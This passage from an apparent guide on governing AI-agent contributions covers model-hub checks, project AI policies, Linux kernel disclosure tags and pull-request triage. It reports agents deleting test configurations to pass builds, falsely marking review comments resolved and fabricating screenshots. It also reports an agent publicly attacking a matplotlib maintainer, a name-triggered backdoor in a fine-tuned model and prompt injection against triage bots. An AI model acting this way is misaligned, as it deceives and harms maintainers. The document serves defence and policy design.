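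Software can check part of the declared origin. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of the weights close to their original values, so a model whose weights don't resemble those of its declared base needs an explanation. The training data is harder to verify, because the hub would have to repeat the training to be sure. The declaration can still help testers decide what to try. In the experiment with German answers, anyone who noticed that the name Michael always appeared in part of the data could have found the backdoor by trying that name in a few questions.

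Testing takes more computing than any other step. At 3,000 prompts per model, a hub that received 1,000 agent-uploaded models a day would have to generate and grade three million answers daily. The operator could instead run a standard set of tests and submit the results, and the hub could repeat a random sample to catch false reports. Models that nobody wants to download could stay at limited visibility indefinitely, and the hub would not have to test them.

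Keeping new models off the trending list places little burden on users and would have hidden the fake OpenAI model from much of its audience. Gated downloads are a greater burden because automated systems have to obtain permission first, and some people have good reason not to leave their names. The hub need only ask for an email address, which is enough to send a warning. Gating also fails once someone uploads a copy elsewhere, which an open licence usually allows.

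An agent can avoid the procedure by posing as a person. The hub should therefore limit the visibility of every new account's first models, whether the uploader claims to be a person or an agent, and let declared agents with a reachable operator move through the queue faster.

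## Writing a project's policy on agent contributions

Open-source projects can set stricter conditions than registries and model hubs, because a maintainer sees every outside change before merging it. Most projects put these conditions in CONTRIBUTING.md, and some add a separate AI policy or an instruction file for coding agents. The rules range from banning all AI-generated code to openly inviting it. Maintainers can't reliably tell whether a model wrote a patch, so some rules depend on contributors' honesty, while others work even when contributors lie.

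### What popular projects have decided

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked at the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They searched the contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM", checked for three common names of AI policy files, and read the matches by hand. They found 118 projects with an AI policy, of which 60 welcomed AI-assisted work, 32 permitted it without encouraging it, and 26 discouraged it. Of the 118 policies, 60 required disclosure and 88 required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews the work and takes responsibility for it.

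These categories are loose. Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, only encourages disclosure, but the study lists it among the projects that require it. The 26 projects that discourage AI include both Mastodon, which "generally" doesn't encourage it, and PostgREST, which forbids it. The search would also have missed rules kept only in instruction files for agents. Even so, most popular projects probably had no AI policy.

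Yang and colleagues studied how projects justify their AI rules. They screened the 800 most-starred repositories, found 37 with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more. These 67 were 58 repositories and nine wider communities, such as foundations. Forty mainly accept AI-assisted work under special conditions, 14 mainly reject it, and 13 apply their ordinary quality standards whatever tool the contributor used. Many projects combine approaches. Of the 40, 43% also exclude something specific, such as pull requests that are entirely AI-generated.

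About a fifth of the policies in each study oppose AI contributions. Both studies started from popular GitHub repositories and probably include many of the same projects, so they don't independently confirm each other. But they cast doubt on the claim in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) that most open-source projects have firmly banned or heavily curtailed AI contributions. Outright bans, at least, are a minority even among projects with a written policy.

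Neither study shows whether any rule works, because both analysed published texts. Yang and colleagues used versions from February 2026 and didn't check whether maintainers enforced them. Nobody yet knows how many bad pull requests a ban prevents or how many good contributors it drives away. To find out, researchers could compare a project's pull requests before and after a new rule with those of a similar project that didn't change its rules.

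### Refusing AI-generated work

The best reason for a ban is legal. When Yang and colleagues checked in February, QEMU was refusing AI-derived work because its maintainers considered its copyright status too uncertain. If a court later ruled that a model had copied protected code, a project with a ban would have less code to find and remove. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes AI output is "tainted code" but lets its core team approve exceptions in writing. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted for a ban in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics.

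Better models weaken the quality argument for banning AI contributions but don't affect the legal one. A ban also spares maintainers from debating each case. However, it turns away useful fixes from people who are honest about using AI, while those who hide it can still get code accepted.

Graphite, a graphics editor, forbids agent-written pull requests and may treat them as malicious spam. Its *AI contribution policy* lets contributors copy snippets of under 40 lines from a chat tool if they check every line and disclose the copying.

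### Disclosure with a responsible person

Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-written code if contributors disclose the tool and how much it did. The "Critical Rule" in a May copy of its contribution guide is "you must understand your code". The guide allows contributors to gain that understanding by questioning an agent about the code, as long as they can then explain the change without one. Under webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, the contributor "is always the author" and has to answer questions during review. Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a policy in October 2025 that also makes contributors accountable for AI-assisted work.

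This approach gives reviewers someone to talk to. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, complain that without such a person, review becomes "babysitting someone's Claude instance". Disclosure also helps reviewers decide how closely to check a contribution.

Many policies are vague about when disclosure is necessary. Hora and Robbes found terms such as "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful", which honest people could interpret differently. Examples are clearer. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* exempts spelling fixes and variable renaming but covers a function written by a chatbot and a change description that a tool translated from another language.

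A few projects don't ask contributors whether they used AI. ClickHouse, a database, tells contributors that they needn't disclose it because AI is a normal tool, like a keyboard. Its maintainers avoid arguments over what counts as AI use, but they lose a hint about where to look for mistakes.

### Barring agents that act alone

A project can accept AI-written code but require a person to send it. The makers of uv, a Python package manager, support AI as a coding tool but add, "We do not allow autonomous agents." LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, adopted a similar rule in early 2026. In the Linux kernel's procedure for finding bugs, an AI assistant prepares a fix for a person to review but "must never send anything itself".

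An agent can open pull requests all night with little effort from its operator. A person who has to read and send each one will send fewer, and can catch pointless changes before they take up a reviewer's time.

The rule needs exceptions for automation that a project has chosen to use, such as Dependabot. *AI usage* (2026), a short rule file in a Google-hosted code repository, bars fully autonomous contributions "unless explicitly allowed".

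### Vouching for newcomers and closing the door

Ghostty also requires first-time contributors to have a maintainer vouch for them before they send a pull request. The newcomer opens a discussion in the "Vouch Request" category and briefly explains, in their own words, what they want to change and why. The maintainer can then turn down a bad idea without having to review any code.

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, has released the system as a tool called Vouch. Projects can extend it into a web of trust across several repositories so that contributors don't have to introduce themselves to each project, but one careless project could then admit an agent to all the others. An agent can also write a convincing introduction. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, a second account vouched for an agent's malicious code, so only maintainers' endorsements should count.

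tldraw, which makes drawing software, has gone further. In February its policy was that it was "not accepting pull requests from external contributors" and would close them automatically until GitHub offered better tools for managing them. Hora and Robbes report that lazygit and PocketBase have also stopped accepting outside pull requests. This saves the most work for reviewers and doesn't require anyone to detect AI. It also shuts out every newcomer, including the people who might have become the next maintainers. A small company with paid developers can live with that more easily than a volunteer project can.

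The programming language project Zig, which strictly bans AI, moved its code from GitHub to the hosting site Codeberg. Its maintainers expected fewer violations of the ban there because GitHub promotes its AI tools heavily.

### Writing instructions for agents

OpenClaw, an AI agent project, calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens". A project that wants agents' help can put instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which many coding agents read before they start work. These instructions can improve a contribution before anyone reviews it.

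The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* gives detailed instructions for assistants that find bugs. An assistant has to read the full process documents, try to reproduce the bug, and stop if it isn't real. Otherwise, it has to write a fix, test it and state what it couldn't test. The document explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

An instruction file works only on agents that read it and whose operators haven't told them to do otherwise. The file should therefore repeat the rules the project publishes for human contributors, so that an agent that ignores it also breaks a rule its operator could have read.

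### Who signs, and why it can't be an AI

Every change to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line naming the person submitting it. By adding the line, that person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Under the kernel's rules, "Only humans can legally certify" it. A model can't hold a copyright or answer in court for a false statement. The person who signs must review all AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and take full responsibility.

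The sign-off makes someone responsible for the contribution, but that person usually can't be certain that the model didn't reproduce code from its training data. QEMU treats this as a reason to refuse AI output, while the kernel project accepts the risk and holds the submitter responsible. Much of the disagreement between projects that ban AI and projects that allow it is about whether a sign-off has any value when the signer can't fully check what they are certifying.

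"Assisted-by" is a separate line that discloses the use of AI without certifying anything. The kernel project first asked for it in the policy released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel developer Sasha Levin had promised to write the policy down without committing to enforce it. The line originally named the tool and model. For example, a patch by Balaji (2026) has "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-4.6-sonnet" followed by his own sign-off. The patch corrected the kernel's checking script, which had been flagging the tag that the policy required.

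In a message to the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Maintainers could find the changes a particular model might have tainted if a court ruled against it, or if it proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He was unsure whether either use would ever prove practical.

### How Linux gave up the tag

In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising. The kernel adopted the shorter form. Maintainers could still see that a contributor had used AI but could no longer search for a particular model's work, and both of Corbet's reasons depended on being able to do that.

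Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the tag entirely. In a message quoted by Pinchart (2026), he argued that contributors used it inconsistently and that nobody had a clear purpose for the information. According to a later reply in the same discussion, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. At least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

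On 8 October, the kernel's leading developers agreed at their annual summit to end the requirement. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, had the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If the same share of changes involved AI, about one in nine of those changes had the tag. This comparison is rough because someone who uses AI for one patch may write the next by hand.

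Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel needed clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use, and that he wouldn't make "stupid rules" against particular tools. By then Kroah-Hartman had also come to support removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

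By November the tag was gone from *AI Coding Assistants*, but the kernel project still asks contributors, in its guidelines for generated content, to describe their tools, their prompts and which parts the tools affected. Participants at the summit suggested putting these details in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent change history. Reviewers get the information when they need it, but AI-written code will be harder to find years later.

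LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, warns that this could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States. That licence, the GPL, relies on copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source code. Purely AI-generated material has no copyright protection in the United States, and people who register a partly AI-generated work must identify the human contribution. The warning seems overstated for Linux, because decades of human-written code remain protected. A tag on 10% of changes would also have been a poor record of which parts were AI-generated. The risk is greater for a new project written mostly by agents, because it may contain little human-written code that copyright can protect.

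### Enforcing rules when nobody can prove AI use

During the July debate, Vlastimil Babka pointed out that people can deny using AI. He wrote that "there is no definite proof" even when a submission has many obvious signs (quoted in Stoakes, 2026). He believed this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management code. The difficulty of proving AI use affects each type of rule to a different degree.

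| Rule | What maintainers can check | What a submitter can hide |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-generated work | Very little, unless the submitter admits it | Any use of AI |
| Disclosure | Whether the statement is there | Whether it is true or complete |
| The submitter must understand the change | Their answers in review | Whether a model wrote the answers |
| No agents acting alone | Odd patterns, such as replies within seconds at all hours | An agent that posts at a human pace |
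| Vouching | Whether a maintainer approved the account | Who is using the account now |
| No outside pull requests | Whether the account belongs to the team | Almost nothing, short of a stolen account |

Bans can still have some effect. Honest people obey them, and QEMU's wording lets maintainers decline work they merely believe to be AI-generated. That gives maintainers an easy way to turn down obvious junk, but someone who wrote every line by hand can also have a contribution declined because it looks too tidy.

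Rules about the work itself are easier to enforce. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to include test logs with functional changes. llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, requires a working demonstration with every security report. An agent can invent a log, but a maintainer can rerun the tests and compare the results. These requirements apply equally to careless people, so maintainers can enforce them without accusing anyone of using AI.

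A threat to ban people who hide their use of AI mainly deters those who already have a reputation in the project. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* warns that people who repeatedly break its rules may lose the right to contribute. An agent with a throwaway account loses nothing if it is banned, so the project needs some other barrier for newcomers.

### Whether honesty costs the discloser

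Contributors have reason to fear that disclosure will count against them. The kernel's guidelines allow maintainers to reject AI-assisted work or review it at a lower priority than human work. Linux Stans reports that some contributors who knew about the tag left it out partly because they feared a backlash. When Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag at the summit, Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

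Nobody has measured how large this penalty is. Yang and colleagues list it as a question for future research, along with how often people disclose AI use. A fair test would have to compare changes of similar quality, since disclosed AI work may fare worse simply because it is worse. But even a small penalty matters if hiding AI use has no consequences, because contributors soon notice that those who disclose wait longer than those who don't.

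A project can reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use by promising not to reject or delay work because of it. Deno, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, tells contributors that there is "no penalty for using AI tools". Reviewers should still ask more questions about AI-written code, since that is the point of disclosure. Terraform, a tool for managing servers, asks agents to identify themselves in a pull request's title in return for "expedited processing". This is a good incentive if it means faster review, but it could also mean faster rejection.

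### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request that proposed a small speed improvement. The maintainers had set the task aside for people learning to contribute, and the project already required a person who could show that they understood the change. Scott Shambaugh closed the request after seeing from the account's website that the account belonged to an AI agent.

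The agent's site then published a post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. The post used his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite and speculated that he felt threatened by AI. The agent linked to it in the pull request discussion. An apology later appeared on the site, but the agent kept sending changes to other projects.

Matplotlib's rule kept the code out, and Shambaugh could apply it because the agent was open about being an agent. But the rule didn't help him deal with the post attacking him. If a person had written it, he or another maintainer could have spoken to them, or at least known who was responsible. This agent's operator had told it to answer comments by itself, so a polite explanation on GitHub reached only the agent and other readers. Shambaugh had to defend himself in public and hope that the operator was reading. The operator eventually came forward anonymously,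 after the post had spread widely.

The dispute also took far more of the maintainers' time than the patch could have saved. An agent can write a long reply in seconds and never gets tired.

If matplotlib had required every agent to have a contactable operator, Shambaugh could have asked that person to take the post down and stop the agent. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would have ignored the rule, but maintainers could then have closed the pull request for lack of a contact, without discussing whether AI belongs in open source. No project rule could have stopped the agent from publishing on its own website.

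### A model policy

Yang and colleagues advise projects to start from the problem they have. A project with too few reviewers may need only general limits on what people submit, but one worried about copyright needs rules specific to AI. The following text suits a volunteer project that wants useful AI-assisted work but can't review everything. A project that can't accept the copyright risk would need to replace the third clause with a ban.

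1. *A person must submit every change, understand it and answer reviewers' questions themselves.* Otherwise, reviewers end up correcting a model through a go-between.
2. *Only that person may add the Signed-off-by line.* Someone who can be held to the statement has to certify the right to submit the code.
3. *Say in the pull request which parts AI wrote and how you tested them. You needn't mention spelling fixes or code completion. We may ask more questions, but we won't reject or delay your change because you told us.* Reviewers need to know where to look, and contributors who expect a penalty will keep quiet.
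4. *Get a maintainer's agreement in an issue before you write a large change or a new feature.* Agents can produce thousands of lines that nobody asked for.
5. *An agent may not open pull requests or post comments by itself unless a maintainer has approved it in advance. Its operator must give us a working contact and be able to stop it.* In the matplotlib case, the maintainers had nobody to address.
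6. *Before your first pull request, describe the change briefly in your own words. Only a maintainer can vouch for you.* This makes throwaway accounts less useful and prevents them from endorsing one another. The project can suspend this clause when it has reviewers to spare.
7. *Maintainers may close any change that they can't review in a reasonable time, without having to show that AI wrote it.* Nobody can prove AI use reliably, and a wrong accusation hurts an honest contributor.
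8. *Maintainers don't have to argue with an agent. They may close its pull request, block its account and report harassment to the hosting service.* An agent can keep a dispute going far longer than a volunteer can.
9. *AGENTS.md repeats these rules for coding agents. We review both files every six months.* Rules on AI go out of date quickly: the Linux kernel introduced its disclosure tag, shortened it and agreed to drop it between April and October 2026.

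## Running the pull-request review queue

A contribution policy defines what a project will accept, but maintainers still have to deal with every pull request that arrives. They can keep up only if most bad ones fail a check that takes little or none of their time.

### How many pull requests agents send

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a press report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. The podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, puts the March figure at 17 million.

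Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of public activity, found an agent's mark on 30.1% of public pull requests in October. In a separate sample of 1,805 recent requests, the share was 21%. The index's weekly and all-time totals contradict each other, so its shares are only a rough guide. They also exclude pull requests from agents that leave no mark.

Much of the research uses the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents. Of these, 33,596 are from repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The requests in this smaller set date from July 2025 or earlier, so they come from much weaker models than today's.

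### How often projects merge them

Published merge rates range from under 1% to over 80%, mainly because researchers have studied very different pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined closed requests from five agents, but only those that a person had commented on. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output.

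| Study | Agent pull requests | Comparison group | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567, from early 2025 | 567 by the same people | 83.8%, against 91.0% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 9,799, in repositories with at least 500 stars | None | 63% |
| Raskin and colleagues | 1,786, up to July 2026 | None | 0.6% |

The 0.6% covers only pull requests that maintainers had already labeled as bad, so it is not a general success rate for agents. These requests appeared in only 76 repositories, and two of those, Hugging Face's transformers library and the Python library Click, accounted for 42% of the total. The true number must be higher, because many projects close such requests without labeling them. The monthly count of labeled requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

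Pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than bad code. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work, and the rest left no evidence of a reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 38% of 600 rejected requests had no meaningful human review.

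### How long review takes and how often authors vanish

Among the merged requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, the median time to merge was 1.23 hours with Claude Code and 1.04 hours without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Maintainers closed the slop requests after a median of about six hours. These figures measure how long a request stayed open, not how long anyone spent reading it, so a project can't use them to estimate its workload.

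In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) counted a rejected pull request as abandoned if a person had given feedback and no new code followed within 14 days. Of the 2,364 requests with human feedback, 3.8% were abandoned. The rate for OpenAI's Codex was 10%. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out abandoned requests that nobody has closed. People abandon pull requests too, often because they lose interest, run out of time or wait too long for a reviewer, according to research summarised in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026).

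### Why strangers' agents are a different case

Many of the agents in these studies were run by someone the project already trusted. Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor open pull requests under the account of the developer who runs them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 43% of review comments on Claude Code pull requests were on those opened by an owner, member or collaborator of the repository. For GitHub's Copilot agent, which has its own bot account, the share was 1%.

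*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives an acceptance rate of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agent requests were merged within a minute and, judging by their figures, nearly all of these came from Codex. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so the developers had probably decided to merge before they opened the request, which may explain part of the gap.

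*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows how much merge rates depend on who has permission to merge. In Airbyte, a tool for moving data, 94% of 162 human pull requests were merged, although someone other than the author had approved only 17 of them. Contributors merged 136 of the others themselves. Only 42% of 169 agent pull requests were merged, but the rate was much higher when another person had approved the agent's work, with 63 of 72 merged.

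An agent that contributes uninvited has no insider to merge its work. The closest evidence on such agents concerns people who contribute to a project only once. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 2025 results for 294 projects with projections from 2023 and 2024 trends. One-time contributors had about 40% of their pull requests merged, instead of the expected 50%, while regular contributors' merge rate was only about 3% below the projection. The study didn't identify who had used AI and had no unaffected projects for comparison, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

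*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that agent pull requests from peripheral developers were accepted at a similar rate to those from core developers, although core developers got more of their work into the main branch. A small group of peripheral developers sent far more requests than the rest.

### How a small increase can overwhelm a queue

In a simple model from queueing theory, requests arrive at random, reviewers take them in order, and some reviews take longer than others. The average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in requests per week, so delays grow increasingly fast as arrivals approach capacity.

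If a project can review 10 requests a week and receives 8, a request takes an average of 1/(10 − 8), or half a week, to get through review. At 9.5 arrivals a week, this rises to two weeks, so 19% more requests quadruple the average time. Above 10, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing, by about 100 requests a year at 12 arrivals a week.

Afroz and colleagues estimate that the 294 projects received 520 more requests a week in 2025 than expected from past trends, an average of fewer than two extra per project. Some projects received more of the increase than others, and even two extra requests a week could overwhelm a small project already close to its limit.

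A quick first check can make an overloaded review queue manageable again. In the table, a full review takes two hours, and reviewers have 20 hours a week.

| Arrivals per week | First check | Requests left for full review | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 12 | Keeps growing |
| 12 | Automatic, rejects 2 | 10 | Keeps growing |
| 12 | Automatic, rejects 4 | 8 | Half a week |
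| 12 | A person looks for six minutes, rejects 4 | 8 | About five days |

The human check takes 1.2 hours a week, which reduces capacity from 10 full reviews to 9.4. It is still worthwhile because the queue would never clear without it. But if one of the four requests rejected each week is a useful fix, the project loses about 50 fixes a year, so rejected contributors need a way to ask for another look.

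The model leaves out second reviews. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of merged Claude Code requests had needed further changes. If the same share of eight weekly requests came back for another full review, reviewers would have 11.6 reviews to do each week and would fall behind. Second reviews are usually shorter, but a project should allow time for them.

The size of a change is an obvious first check. Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which requests would attract the most reviews and comments, using features such as the number of files and lines changed. By flagging 20% of all requests, the model caught 69% of these. It was less accurate on repositories that weren't in its training data.

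However, a size limit would miss most slop. The median request in the study by Raskin and colleagues changed only 37 lines. A limit would also catch large changes that a project needs, so exceeding it is a better reason to ask for a plan than to reject the request.

### Agreed issues, templates and automated tests

Triage should start with the checks that take maintainers the least time, though there is little evidence for individual steps. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about how projects and companies are responding to agents, and found no test of whether any of the measures improved review. The most common measure that projects reported adopting was restricting who may contribute.

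The first step is to agree on the change in an issue, a public entry describing a bug or a proposed feature. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports that the website tool Docusaurus requires this because it sometimes receives thousand-line AI-generated features that nobody asked for. Software can check whether a pull request links to an issue, but two-thirds of the slop pull requests already did. It is better to check whether a maintainer has approved the idea or assigned the issue to that contributor.

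The next step is a template for the pull-request description. AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, had about 150 open pull requests in May, many of them written by agents. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that its maintainers threaten to close any request that doesn't follow their template. They built a tool to do this but didn't need to run it, because agents complied. People were more likely to ignore the template, so the maintainer Nicholas Tindle is more lenient with them. Automatic closing could therefore turn away more people than agents.

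AutoGPT's template also calls for a test plan. The wording prompts an agent to load a skill that starts the application and tests the agent's own change.

Automated tests come next. AutoGPT blocks a merge until tests cover enough of the code, and agents whose requests are blocked then write the missing tests. Tindle says the project now almost never gets broken changes. Instead, it gets working changes that don't fit its plans, a problem no automated test can detect.

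Agents can also tamper with the tests. Raskin and colleagues found pull requests in which agents had edited a project's workflow or deleted its test configuration to make the build pass. A project should run its own copy of the tests and send any test changes to a maintainer.

AutoGPT and Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, also require contributors to sign a licence agreement before their work is merged. On AutoGPT, contributors must log in through a browser to sign, which Tindle says agents are bad at, and the project closes requests still unsigned after a week. Kubernetes checks that every named co-author has signed, so a request that lists an AI as a co-author fails. Neither check would stop an agent that can use its operator's browser and leaves its own name off the request.

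### Capping open requests per author

In February 2026, GitHub let maintainers turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators (GitHub, 2026). Turning them off also hides the existing ones. In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation could set one cap for all its repositories.

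GitHub lets projects cap each user's open pull requests at any number from 1 to 1,000, according to *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, a message from Choinière (2026) to fellow maintainers of the mapping software GRASS. He left the list of exemptions empty so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account. Maintainers of the coding tool Kilo Code ask contributors to have no more than three pull requests open.

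A per-account cap on pull requests, like an upload quota on a registry, does little when many accounts send one request each. On Click, 256 accounts sent the 291 slop requests, so a cap of one could have blocked at most 35 of them. On transformers, 298 accounts sent 454 slop requests, so the same cap could have blocked at most 156.

In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, maintainers of AutoGPT, Homebrew and OpenClaw welcome the cap, but the article gives no figures for its effect. It acknowledges that a cap in one repository doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of others, and says GitHub is exploring ways to catch this.

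GitHub also plans to automatically exempt contributors from the cap if, for example, they have an older account or have already had a request merged. Maintainers would then not have to manage a list of exemptions by hand. But an agent could meet either condition over time, so a project that expects deliberate abuse should keep choosing its exemptions itself.

### Asking the contributor to explain

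Once a request has passed the automated checks, a maintainer can ask a question that only someone who understands the change should be able to answer. According to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI*, the project closes a request if the contributor can't personally explain it, and it doesn't let contributors rely on AI for their replies. The testing tool Vitest labels a request "maybe automated" if it appears to have had no human involvement, and closes it after three days unless a real person responds.

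A current model can answer most questions about code it has just written. Convincing answers are harder to fake when the questions are about the contributor's own experience, such as what they were doing when they ran into the bug and what they saw on the screen. An agent can still make something up, and one mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues had received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist. But a maintainer who knows the program has a good chance of spotting the invention, and asking takes much less time than a full review.

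### What AI reviewers can do

An AI reviewer reads the change and comments on possible bugs, missing tests or departures from the project's style. The contributor can fix these before a maintainer gets involved. Kubernetes tried Copilot first, but only maintainers could request a review from it. In mid-2026 the project introduced CodeRabbit in a few repositories, and says feedback has been positive after some tuning. One of these repositories, agent-sandbox, labels pull requests with unresolved AI comments so reviewers can leave them until later.

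More AI feedback doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and Abrar, 2026) analysed 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 pull requests from agents and found no meaningful link between the quality of the comments and whether projects accepted the requests or how quickly they dealt with them. AutoGPT turned off a bot that explained every failed test, because its constant comments were almost as much of a nuisance as the failures. The project also has a more thorough system that uses eight agents to run and test a change, but it costs so much that AutoGPT reserves it for very small and very large requests.

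Maintainers disagree more about AI reviewers than about automated tests. In the survey of 229 practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they were likely to adopt stricter automated tests, while 48% said they were likely to adopt AI review as a first filter and 39% said they were unlikely to.

Some projects already rely heavily on AI review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopted coding agents. Amplifying found that only 44% of 268 merged pull requests from agents had a human reviewer other than the author.

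A project should let an AI reviewer comment on changes but not approve them. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal review agents work this way, whereas GitHub's reviewer can approve changes. If an AI approval counts toward the number a project requires, one agent can write a change and another can approve it without a person reading it. The two agents may even be the same model and miss the same mistakes.

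### What is left for human reviewers

People should decide whether the project wants the change and how it fits with the rest of the code. Farrag examined 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5% pointed to existing code outside the change, such as a function that the agent could have reused. The method missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher. Comments on humans' pull requests followed a similar pattern, which suggests that outside contributors, whether human or agent, need this help.

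Reviewers also need to check that an agent has acted on their comments. Some agents mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, so the AutoGPT project instructs agents to link to the exact commit that fixed the problem. A reviewer can then open the link and check whether the commit addresses the comment.

Maintainers don't have to accept a change just because it works. As Tindle points out, they will have to maintain the code long after the contributor has gone. If they like the idea but not the code, they can close the pull request, write their own version and credit the contributor as a co-author.

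### AI-written security reports

Security reports cause a worse version of the same problem, because maintainers can't safely ignore them. An OpenSSF official quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* said a popular project used to receive two or three a week, but some now get hundreds at once. He estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of work. At that rate, a hundred reports would take one person 5 to 20 full working weeks.

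For six years, the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, paid rewards for valid reports of flaws. Afroz and colleagues write that the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, and the project ended the rewards in January 2026. If each report takes two hours to review, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about 12 hours to between 40 and 60.

After a month's break, curl started accepting security reports again through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programs, but without paying for them. This removes a reason to send weak reports in bulk, but it may also deter skilled researchers who look for flaws for a living. Axios gives no figures on how the change has worked.

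Banning AI-written reports would also keep out good ones. The security company Aisle, for example, used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A project can instead require a working demonstration, as llama.cpp does, and run it on an isolated machine before anyone reads the explanation. It can also compare new reports with earlier ones, since several people may point similar models at the same code. Reports that fail these checks but describe serious flaws still deserve a quick look from a person, because some real flaws are hard to reproduce.

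### Protecting the automated checks

Attackers also target automated checks. The hackerbot-claw campaign attacked workflows that start when someone opens a pull request. Agents have also attacked AI triage bots, which sort new issues and pull requests, by placing instructions in the text the bots read. An attacker may be able to make a bot use any publishing token or permission to change the repository that it has.

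Any check that handles unreviewed input should run without secrets or write access, whether it is an AI bot reading a pull-request description or a test running submitted code. It should run on a temporary machine that does not share a cache with the release workflow, because the TanStack attackers got in through a shared cache.

Some checks need to change the pull request, for example by adding a label. A project can split such a check into two jobs. The first reads the contribution and can only output a result. The second can add labels but never sees the contribution. It accepts only results from a short fixed list, such as "tests failed" or "needs a person", so an attacker who takes over the first job can at most cause a wrong label.

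The first version of AutoGPT's test-explaining bot ran Claude Code inside the project's workflows, which required storing another broad credential there. The team later found that Copilot could do the job without one. They also found that tools they had tried and dropped still had access to the project's GitHub account. Maintainers who experiment with AI reviewers should revoke a tool's access when they stop using it, because anyone who compromises the tool's supplier could use that access.

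## Taking packages down, restoring them and telling those affected

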